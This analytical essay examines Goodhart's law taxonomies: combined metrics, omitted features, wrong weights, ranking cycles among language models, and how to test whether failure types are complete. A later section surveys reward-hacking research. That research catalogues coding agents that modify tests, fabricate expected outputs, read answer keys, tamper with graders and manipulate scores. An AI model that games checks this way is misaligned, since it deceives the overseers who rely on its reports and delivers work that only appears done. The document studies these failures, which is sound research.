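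Combining metrics can also change the point at which optimization becomes harmful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a dialogue. They used two scores, one for how closely the wording matched a human reply and one for whether the intent, such as informing or asking, matched. When they optimized either score alone, a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. They then estimated the pair of score values that gave the highest quality, and these differed from the values at which quality had peaked in the separate runs.

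The footnote is therefore right about the general pattern, but limits that are safe for each metric alone may not be safe when the two are combined. The evidence is weak because it comes from one task, other automatic metrics were used in place of human judges, and the best combination is a point on a fitted surface that no training run reached.

Some advice to use multiple metrics assumes that nobody combines them into one score. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recommend a slate of metrics and warn against reducing it to a single score. They quote a management writer's observation that it is much harder to game several metrics at once. His example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. But a bonus is a single sum of money, so the firm still had to combine the seven criteria.

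Adding the metrics into a plain total removes much of the protection that comes from using several. Suppose an hour of staff time adds either 1 point to a school's test score or 2 points to its attendance score. A school that maximizes the total will spend every hour on attendance. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent this.

### Features that the total leaves out

The ministry will probably miss something however many metrics it adds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They treat the state of the world as a list of features, such as knowledge, health and friendship. The goal V increases with every feature, but the proxy U depends on only some of them. Each feature has a minimum value. Increasing any feature takes more resources, and total resources are limited.

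They prove that if optimization settles on a state where U is as high as possible, every omitted feature is at its minimum. If one weren't, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, which would free resources without affecting U, and use them to increase a feature that U counts. U would then rise, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

Their example is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the result depends on how many of the four the proxy adds up. (The figures are calculated from their formulas.)

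| Features in the proxy | V when the proxy is highest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Each additional metric helps, but V can still fall if the system starts with a good balance. For example, if revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, V is 16. Maximizing revenue and engagement lowers V to 14.1.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every feature uses up resources. If tired pupils score badly, a ministry that pursues scores has no reason to cut their sleep. Reducing omitted features to their minimum can also be harmless, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth gives a case where V = x + 2y, U = y and x + y can't exceed 5. Maximizing U drives x to its minimum, but this also maximizes V, because each unit of y adds twice as much to V as the unit of x it replaces.

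### When leaving a feature out does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under a compactness condition, maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes V below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall low enough. The condition is that, for every level, the set of states that are within the cost limit and have V at or above that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' minimums. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the cost limit or becomes undesirable.

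Neth tests the condition on a small example. Let x be happiness and y be beauty, with V = x + y. Only happiness is easy to measure, so U = x. The limits are

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32, which gives V ≈ 6.64. Maximizing U leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where V is only 4.25. The table shows one possible route from a start at (3, 3), on which beauty falls only when the limit requires it. (Neth makes no assumption about the route.)

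| Happiness (U) | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, V rises with U. Later, giving up beauty adds very little happiness, only 0.08 for the last unit.

Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss. The example satisfies compactness from any starting point, yet an optimizer that starts at (2, 2) raises V slightly, from 4 to 4.25. V doesn't end lower because beauty has a minimum. If beauty could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7.

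Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a lower bound. Suppose we replace V with 1/(1 + e^(−V)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Maximizing U still leads to the same poor corner. But every feasible state now has a value above 0, however little happiness or beauty it contains, so the set of states with a value of at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact.

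Neth prefers two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest V keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then never gives the best result.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

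The example meets Minimal Balance from either starting state, (2, 2) or (3, 3), because the best state contains some beauty. Maximizing U loses about 2.40 compared with that best state. The example meets Actual Balance from (3, 3), where maximizing U loses 1.75 compared with the starting state, but not from (2, 2), where it gains 0.25.

Given the earlier theorem, Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem shows that the omitted feature ends at its minimum, and Actual Balance is the condition that all such outcomes are worse than the start. The condition is still useful, because officials can ask whether any gain in test scores would make up for having no friendship or health. Neth's results describe only the long run, so officials can't use them to predict how soon the harm will begin.

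### Whether omission is extremal Goodhart

If officials studied happiness and V in places where beauty stayed close to 3 and resources were plentiful, they would find that V rises one for one with happiness. Beyond a happiness of 3.58, the cost limit forces beauty down and the relationship reverses. This is extremal Goodhart through model insufficiency, because the full formula, V = x + y, holds throughout, but the officials left out beauty, which barely varied in their data.

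Manheim and Garrabrant would call beauty an "ignored additional cause". A very high U rules out beauty, so beauty does more than worsen regressional Goodhart, which is all that ordinary noise would do.

The extremal label needs some qualification because Neth, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, treats optimization as a process that changes the world. If officials move resources from beauty to happiness, their intervention breaks the relationship, so the failure is also causal. The failure is purely extremal only if officials choose among places that already exist.

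The 2018 definition also doesn't depend on whether optimization does harm. The optimizer that starts at (2, 2) can raise V to 6 before V falls to 4.25, so the relationship collapses even though V ends higher than it started. If a society already uses all its resources and has a happiness of 3.5, however, more happiness lowers V from the first step. Neth's conditions count this as proxy failure. But if officials have only ever seen states like these, optimization had no useful relationship to break, so the 2018 definition excludes the case.

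### Wrong weights

A total can include every feature and still weigh them wrongly. Neth distinguishes this from omission, and his theorem doesn't cover it. His example can show the difference, though, if U counts both features but gives happiness too much weight. (The calculations are illustrative.)

| Proxy | Happiness | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3x + y | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
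| 9x + y | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| x | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Tripling the weight on happiness lowers the result by only about 0.4, which still leaves it better than a start at (3, 3). As beauty grows scarce, gaining more of it requires giving up so little happiness that even a small weight protects some of it. The error in the weights has to reach 19 to 1 before it is as bad as leaving beauty out.

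Wrong weights are much more dangerous when the rate of exchange stays constant. The school in the earlier example can gain 1 test point or 2 attendance points per hour. If an hour of teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour spent on attendance adds half a unit, the best V the school can reach in ten hours is 10. When the ministry gives an attendance point a weight of 0.49, the school spends all ten hours teaching. At 0.51, it spends all ten on attendance and V falls to 5. The correct weight is 0.25, because each attendance point adds a quarter of a unit of learning. The ministry can therefore set the weight at nearly double the correct value without harm, but any weight above 0.5 does as much damage as leaving the test out of the total.

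In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both kinds of error on small simulated agents. They built nine flawed reward functions for tasks such as controlling traffic and managing an epidemic. One of the four with wrong weights led to a lower true reward, as did three of another four that replaced or left out something that mattered. One of these three ignored the political cost of restrictions during an epidemic. Larger models learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low but could have provoked public unrest.

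Four cases of each kind are too few to show that wrong weights are generally safer. One of the other misweighted rewards, in a video game, also became harmful when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer. The true reward rose at first and then fell, as it does in many cases of extremal Goodhart.

### Criteria that rank options in a cycle

So far there has been a correct V, even if nobody could measure all of it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, describe a case where the criteria themselves don't supply one. They examined a benchmark that records several metrics for language models on 57 subjects. These are the results for three older models on formal logic, where less time and shorter output count as better:

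| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. If "better" means better on most criteria, the three models form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

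No function V can represent this preference, since V would have to be higher for GPT-4 than for Qwen1.5, higher for Qwen1.5 than for GPT-3.5, and higher for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4. A user who always switches to the preferred model would cycle through the three forever, even though each switch gives a better result on two of the three criteria and every proxy still tracks what it is a proxy for.

Averaging each model's ranks avoids the cycle, but here it produces a three-way tie. It also lets irrelevant options affect the result. On high school world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a rank for time. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects. A developer could exploit this by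 entering a weak model to push a rival down, which would be ordinary adversarial Goodhart.

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that the difficulty goes beyond these two methods. With at least three options and two criteria, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting all these conditions:

- If every criterion ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
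- The order of A and B depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Some sets of criteria avoid the problem in Arrow's theorem. Majority rule works if the options can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one point highest and ranks options lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of them. Arrow's theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone. A weighted sum also uses the sizes of the differences, so it can avoid the problem, but somebody has to choose the scales and weights.

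A defender of the four types can reply that any such choice defines a goal. Once a user decides how much accuracy is worth a second of waiting, each model has a single V and the cycle disappears. A score that gives a criterion the wrong weight or leaves it out then fails in the ways described above.

This reply works well for a user who settles the trade-off before choosing a score, but it is much weaker if the score is the only statement of the trade-off. A ministry that picks convenient weights for its league table and then treats the total as its goal can never fail by that goal. If people disagree about the weights, each of them has a V under this reply but the ministry does not, which is the problem of indeterminate goals again.

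### Which aggregation failures reduce

| Failure | By definition | By model | By remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the total | Regressional | Yes | Yes |
| Omitted features | Usually extremal or causal | Partly | Partly |
| Wrong weights | Usually extremal or causal | Partly | Partly |
| Criteria in a cycle, with no chosen trade-off | No | No | No |

The omission and weighting failures are also adversarial if schools with their own goals shift the resources. Neither failure fits any of the four types if the total never tracked the goal.

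Of the original models, Garrabrant's disc comes closest to representing an omitted feature. It caps the sum of two squared quantities, so pushing one to its limit forces the other to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example similarly caps the sum of four squares. But the disc doesn't represent separate features, so it can't show what happens when the ministry adds a metric or changes a weight.

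Optimizing less hard helps with omitted features and wrong weights when V rises before it falls. In Neth's example, an optimizer that starts at (3, 3) and stops at a happiness of 3.58 ends within 0.1 of the best possible V. Optimizing less hard helps little in the school example with constant rates of exchange, because the wrong weight leads the optimizer in the wrong direction from the first hour.

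Other remedies use the separate components. Moskovitz and colleagues adjust the weights during training so that no component goes past its useful range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted features constant or regularly changing which features the proxy counts. At (4, 2) in Neth's example, resources spent on beauty add four times as much to V as the same resources spent on happiness, so the proxy should switch to counting beauty. Neth objects that making such changes requires officials to measure every feature and its effect on V, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

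None of these remedies settles a cycle. To do that, somebody has to choose a trade-off or accept an incomplete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that benchmark designers usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. They could instead rank one option above another only when every criterion agrees. That would leave every pair of the three language models unranked, which doesn't help a user who has to pick one.

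## What it would mean for the list to be complete

The cycle among the three language models fits none of the four types, but that doesn't contradict Garrabrant, who left his list open. Mateusz, by contrast, calls the scheme of structure, function and randomness "complete", and *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes its 54 categories of cheating by coding agents as "exhaustive". Whether such a claim is true, or even interesting, depends on what "complete" means.

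### Four claims under one word

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Every case falls under at least one type. | A Goodhart effect that meets no type's definition |
| Every case falls under exactly one type. | A single failure that meets two definitions |
| The list names every mechanism. | Two failures that share a label but come about in different ways |
| Each type has its own remedy. | Cases of one type that need different remedies |

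Manheim and Garrabrant write that their types "often occur together". This doesn't by itself refute the claim that every case falls under exactly one type, since a patient can have both flu and a broken leg without the two diagnoses overlapping. A single failure that fits two types is a problem for the claim. For example, when a teacher alters grades to earn a bonus, the failure is both causal and adversarial.

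A list can easily cover every case if it includes a type called "other" or one very broad type. For example, a list with only two entries, "the regulator caused it" and "something else caused it", covers every possible failure. Making the types exclusive is nearly as easy, since overlapping types can be put in a fixed order and each case assigned to the first one that fits. Neither method helps with claims about mechanisms or remedies, so those are the claims worth arguing about.

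Whether a list is complete also depends on the definition of a Goodhart effect. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition excludes the worthless exam whose layout schools waste hours practising, and Mateusz's excludes the developer who knowingly builds windmills that slow the wind. Under a wider definition, each case could be a Goodhart effect that the corresponding list leaves out. Mateusz's list and the four types could both be complete by their own definitions and still cover different cases.

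The class of models matters too. Suppose V and the noise are independent normal variables and the regulator can only select. Regressional Goodhart is then the only type that can occur, so a list of one is complete. Adding a boundary like the edge of Garrabrant's disc makes extremal failure possible. Letting the regulator intervene makes causal failure possible, and a second agent brings in adversarial failure. Nothing in this sequence shows that the list can stop growing there. The next model might include a reward function that the agent can rewrite, or a goal that changes while people pursue it. (None of the authors makes this argument.)

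### What a proof would need

To prove that a list covers every case, we have to describe everything that could go wrong and divide it into parts with nothing left over. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a very simple division of this kind, in which the proxy U equals the goal V plus a discrepancy. Nothing is left over because the discrepancy is defined as U minus V. Every failure of the proxy must therefore involve the discrepancy, but this is uninformative.

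The scheme of structure, function and randomness is a more useful division. If the regulator's causal model has the same arrows, functions and distributions as the true one, the two are the same model and give the same probabilities for the results of any action. So if the regulator's probabilities are wrong, at least one of the three parts must be wrong. Mateusz doesn't present this as a proof, but it follows from his definitions.

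The proof doesn't show that each failure belongs to exactly one part. Suppose a ministry believes that an hour of exam technique adds 0.5 units to learning. If it adds nothing, there should be no arrow, and the error is about structure. If it adds 0.01 units, the arrow is right and the formula is wrong, so the error is about function. The ministry has made almost the same mistake in both cases and needs the same correction.

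Function and randomness can be just as hard to separate. A diagram might say that a score equals learning plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, or learning plus twice a noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both describe the same scores. A ministry that thinks the noise is half its real size could therefore have the wrong distribution or the wrong multiplier. (These examples are illustrative.)

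One could file each failure under its earliest error in Mateusz's order, which puts structure first and randomness last, but that error may not be the harmful one. For example, a ministry might overlook an arrow that hardly matters and also badly misjudge how much an extra lesson helps.

The proof also takes several things as given, and each leaves something out.

Mateusz counts a missing variable as an error about structure, which works once somebody can name the variable. In Manheim's example of dietary fat, the effect on health depends on which fats a person cuts, so a diagram with a single node for total fat has no correct formula for that effect. Until somebody distinguishes the kinds of fat, there is no true diagram in the regulator's own terms to compare with the regulator's diagram.

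Mateusz's diagrams contain no loops, and for simplicity he assumes that the regulator first learns by observing and only later acts. A concert app that keeps republishing the last observed driving time does both continually. Giving each evening its own variables removes the loop, and the app's mistake is then an error about structure, because it ignores the effect of its own forecasts. But we can't tell from that label whether the forecasts will settle. Mateusz expects his ideas to extend to continuous learning but doesn't show that they do.

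The scheme normally needs the goal to be a utility function, but if randomness is negligible, Mateusz requires only that every set of available actions has a best member. The cycle among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 fails even this requirement, because each model loses to one of the others. A user could have a fully correct diagram of accuracy, time and length and still have no best model to choose.

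A regulator with limited computation may have the right diagram and still work out the wrong action from it. Mateusz classes this as a functional error, along with mistakes about the functions themselves. The scheme still covers this case, but only because "functional error" now includes cases in which every function is correct.

### Why the four types have no such proof

Among Garrabrant's types, regressional and extremal Goodhart concern how V is distributed among states with a high U, causal Goodhart concerns what the regulator did, and adversarial Goodhart concerns who else was involved. Unlike the arrows, functions and distributions of a causal model, these types are not parts of a single object. One failure could therefore fit all four types and another could fit none, and the definitions alone would not rule that out. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raised this difficulty about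 mixed lists.

A defender could recast the list as three questions and ask them in order:

1. Did another agent's action break the relationship between U and V? If so, the failure is adversarial.
2. If not, did the regulator intervene? If so, it is causal.
3. If the regulator only selected, does the old relationship still hold among the selected states? If it does, the failure is regressional. If it doesn't, the failure is extremal.

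Once the scope condition has excluded failures that nobody's optimization caused, every remaining case gets exactly one label because of the order in which the questions are asked. (None of the papers makes this argument.) The first question labels everything another agent does as adversarial before anyone asks how it works, although adversaries work through the other three mechanisms. The rule therefore gives no assurance about mechanisms or remedies.

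### One person's attempt to apply the types

A list that passes these tests is still of little use if people can't apply it. The forum post *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* tries all four types on one proxy for good reasoning and communication. The proxy is whether people who start out disagreeing end up agreeing.

| Type | An example from the exercise |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The people who agree with you most turn out to share your background, such as a doctorate in economics. |
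| Extremal | You would get the most agreement from an identical copy of yourself, or as the dictator of a small country. |
| Causal | You come to believe that agreement produces good reasoning, so you regard any discussion that ends in disagreement as a bad one. |
| Adversarial | Yes-men learn to sound persuaded. |

The writer found power the hardest example to classify. People tend to agree with those who have power over them, so power raises agreement without improving anyone's reasoning. The writer first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and invited readers to argue that it was extremal.

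Each answer fits a different version of the case. If staff pretend to agree because it helps their careers, the failure is adversarial. If a manager seeks promotion because people agree more with senior managers, the manager is intervening on an extra cause of the proxy, which is causal. If somebody looks for good reasoners by picking those who win the most agreement, power is part of the noise, and the failure is regressional. A dictator is the extremal version. Some of the writer's indecision may therefore come from an incomplete description, and not from vague definitions. (This diagnosis is not the writer's.)

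The boundary between regressional and extremal failure caused a different problem, because the writer could turn a regressional example into an extremal one by exaggerating it, so that power became dictatorship. The writer called the two the same type of error with a "whopping quantitative distinction", but kept both labels because they prompt different advice. Warning someone against overvaluing agreement from like-minded people is useful, but hardly anyone needs a warning against accidentally becoming a dictator.

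A reader suggested a sharper rule, under which a measure suffers regressional Goodhart if it stops working as soon as anyone optimizes it, and extremal Goodhart if it works for a while and then stops. The reader's example of regressional Goodhart was an empty email inbox, which is a decent sign that someone has dealt with their work until they set up a filter that deletes all incoming mail. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this example is metric manipulation, a sub-case of causal Goodhart. The rule also conflicts with Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the option with the highest U when the failure is only regressional.

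This is weak evidence, because one person invented and sorted all the examples, which gives no measure of how often two people would agree. Still, the exercise suggests that a list can be useful without being a partition. The writer reported that the causal type was the most productive, because it prompted a long list of examples that then fell into three groups.

### Types that look alike in data

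Measurements may not settle the question either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimized language models against a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement (V), and smaller models trained on its choices served as the proxy (U). In one method, a language model wrote n answers and the experimenters kept the one with the highest U. As n grew, V rose and then fell, following the formula

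V = d(α − βd)

Here V is measured from the language model's original average, and d indicates how far selection has moved the answers away from that model's usual output. (Its square is log n − (n − 1)/n.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, V peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and has slipped to 1.16 by n = 60,000, the largest number they tried. (The coefficients are illustrative.)

Gao and colleagues then matched the types to the formula. They attributed the gap between α and the steeper rise of the proxy to regressional Goodhart, and expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of β. They thought causal Goodhart would behave like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. They didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

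They attributed the fall in V to extremal failure partly because independent, normally distributed noise can't produce it. They acknowledged that noise with another distribution might. Heavy-tailed noise can, so a fall in V doesn't show which type of failure caused it.

A larger fall would be more informative. If the noise is independent of V, a better answer is always at least as likely to win as a worse one, however heavy the tail. Selection therefore can't push expected V below the original average. A result below that average would rule out independent noise as the only cause. But with the illustrative coefficients, reaching it would take about 200 billion answers to each prompt. (Gao and colleagues don't propose this check.)

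They also use answer length to illustrate two different types. In their extremal example, longer answers are better within the training data, but the pattern fails for answers longer than any in that data. In their causal example, length and quality are correlated because informative answers tend to be long, but choosing longer answers doesn't improve quality. To tell these apart, one would have to lengthen some answers of ordinary length without adding information and check whether the gold model scored them higher. By Garrabrant's test, the causal example isn't causal, because the experimenters only selected among answers.

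Types of failure that can't be told apart from a curve may be distinguishable by their remedies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula, V = d(α − β log d). If experimenters covered the same distance in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, and the coefficients stayed the same, the formula implies a gain of βd log k. With β = 0.1, d = 10 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. Fresh labels would therefore reduce the loss from the β term but leave any regressional failure in the α term unchanged. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for this gain but did not test it.

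### How recent work sorts reward hacks

Since 2025, researchers have collected thousands of examples of AI systems cheating on tasks, but have mostly sorted them by criteria other than Goodhart type. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merges eleven datasets with 92,761 entries and sorts them into six categories based on what a model did and what it targeted. Modifying a test counts as "evaluation gaming", patching the program that runs the tests as "environment exploitation", and overwriting the function that grades them as "reward tampering". All three would be close to metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's account.

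*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts hacks by where the exploit happens, such as the surface features of an answer, the evaluator or the surrounding environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses only two categories, flawed rewards and environments that let an agent bypass the challenge. The usual fix is to revise the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. The paper describes the categories as overlapping and the boundary between them as fuzzy.

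People can agree on categories like these, at least in favourable conditions. Deshpande and colleagues asked three software engineers to review coding sessions and reported an agreement of 0.82 on the type of hack, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 39% of the sessions had more than one type. But an AI system had written the sessions after seeing the list of categories, so they were probably easier to classify than sessions produced without it. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports weaker agreement among language models used as judges, which agreed more about how suspicious a run was than about its category.

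Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, come closest to sorting real hacks by Goodhart type. They used a collection from Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, who had prompted three AI models to pass automated checks without solving the tasks as intended. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed 3,632 hacks and sorted them into 11 categories. The categories overlap, with nearly 1.8 labels per hack on average. Belenky and colleagues say that the 11 categories map onto the four types, but they place only four:

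| Category | What the agent does | Hacks | Type assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow implementation | Passes the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | Extremal |
| Output spoofing | Fabricates the expected output | 1,071 | Extremal |
| Constraint loophole | Obeys the letter of the task and violates its intent | 849 | Causal |
| Structural extraction | Reads the checker's code or the answer key | 529 | Adversarial |

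None of the four is regressional. The seven omitted categories include the ones most like tampering: replacing system programs, altering shared data, and manipulating timers or scores.

Belenky and colleagues' definitions also differ from the 2018 ones. They call a failure adversarial if an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal. By that definition, every hack in the collection should be adversarial, because the agents had instructions to look for exploits. They also say each type implies a different mitigation, but they don't test any mitigations, and they leave the labelling of individual hacks to future work.

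They had earlier tried to get categories from the data instead. They grouped similar runs automatically, asked a language model to name the groups, and used the names in the next round of training. After three rounds they had four names, and the groups were almost unrelated to whether the agent had cheated. They concluded that the names reflected the prompt more than the data.

No study published by October 2026 appears to have asked several people to independently assign Goodhart types to the same real cases, so nobody knows how reliable the labels are.

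### A test of the types

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggested collecting many known examples, from AI and from human incentive schemes, and sorting them into Garrabrant's types. With a few additions, this could become a proper test. (The design below is not from any of the authors, and its numbers are illustrative.)

The organizers would start with a fixed set of about 100 descriptions. People who don't know the four types should write them, so that nobody shapes a case to fit. Each description should state the goal, the proxy, how the two were related beforehand, who acted, and whether they selected or intervened. Leaving those facts out would repeat the problem with power. The set should also include drift and invalid proxies, because the four types would be uninformative if they fit every case.

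Several raters would then work separately from the 2018 definitions. They could choose one type, several or none. Raw agreement would be misleading, since two raters who called everything adversarial would agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the formula

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose two raters agree on 70 cases out of 100. If each uses the four types equally often, P_e is 0.25 and kappa is 0.60. If each calls 70% of the cases adversarial and divides the rest equally, P_e is 0.52 and kappa is only 0.38. A collection made up entirely of AI systems that cheat would probably be lopsided in this way, so the organizers should balance the examples.

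Measuring agreement precisely would also require enough cases. A kappa of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.72 with 100 cases, but about 0.33 to 0.87 with 20. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on incidents. With so few risks, the weighted kappa of 0.20 has a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

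The organizers should publish which pairs of types raters confuse, as well as the overall figure. Confusing regressional with extremal failure matters a great deal because their remedies are opposite, but it matters less if raters confuse causal with adversarial failure and the same safeguard works against both.

High agreement wouldn't be enough, because raters could achieve it by following the three ordered questions mechanically. The organizers would also need to find out whether a label predicts what works. For this they could build simulated tasks in which they know V, have raters label each failure, and then try every remedy on every task. *Goodhart Taxonomy* supplies the predictions:

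| Label | Remedy that should work best |
|---|---|
| Regressional | A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal |
| Extremal | Choosing a high value of U, but not an extreme one |
| Causal | Selecting among existing states instead of intervening |
| Adversarial | Keeping the proxy secret |

Garrabrant had little confidence in the last of these, so its failure would count less against the list. The trial should also include remedies he didn't propose, such as protecting the record, measuring how people respond to a rule, or collecting fresh labels. If the four types are a reliable guide to choosing a remedy, the remedy in the table should raise V more than the others do.

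The labels would have to predict the best remedy more often than a simple rule that ignores them. If securing the checker is the best remedy in 30 of 60 tasks, for example, always securing the checker is right half the time. The four types should also be compared with other schemes, especially the two categories in *AI Finds A Way*, which already come with fixes. If those two categories predict the best remedy as well as the four types do, practitioners have little reason to use the longer list.

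A trial like this could support or refute the claim that each type has its own remedy, but it could provide much less evidence about whether the four types cover every case. Even if raters found a type for all 100 of a random sample of Goodhart effects, as many as 3% of the population they were drawn from could still fit none of the four. The trial would also provide no evidence about kinds of failure that nobody has recorded.
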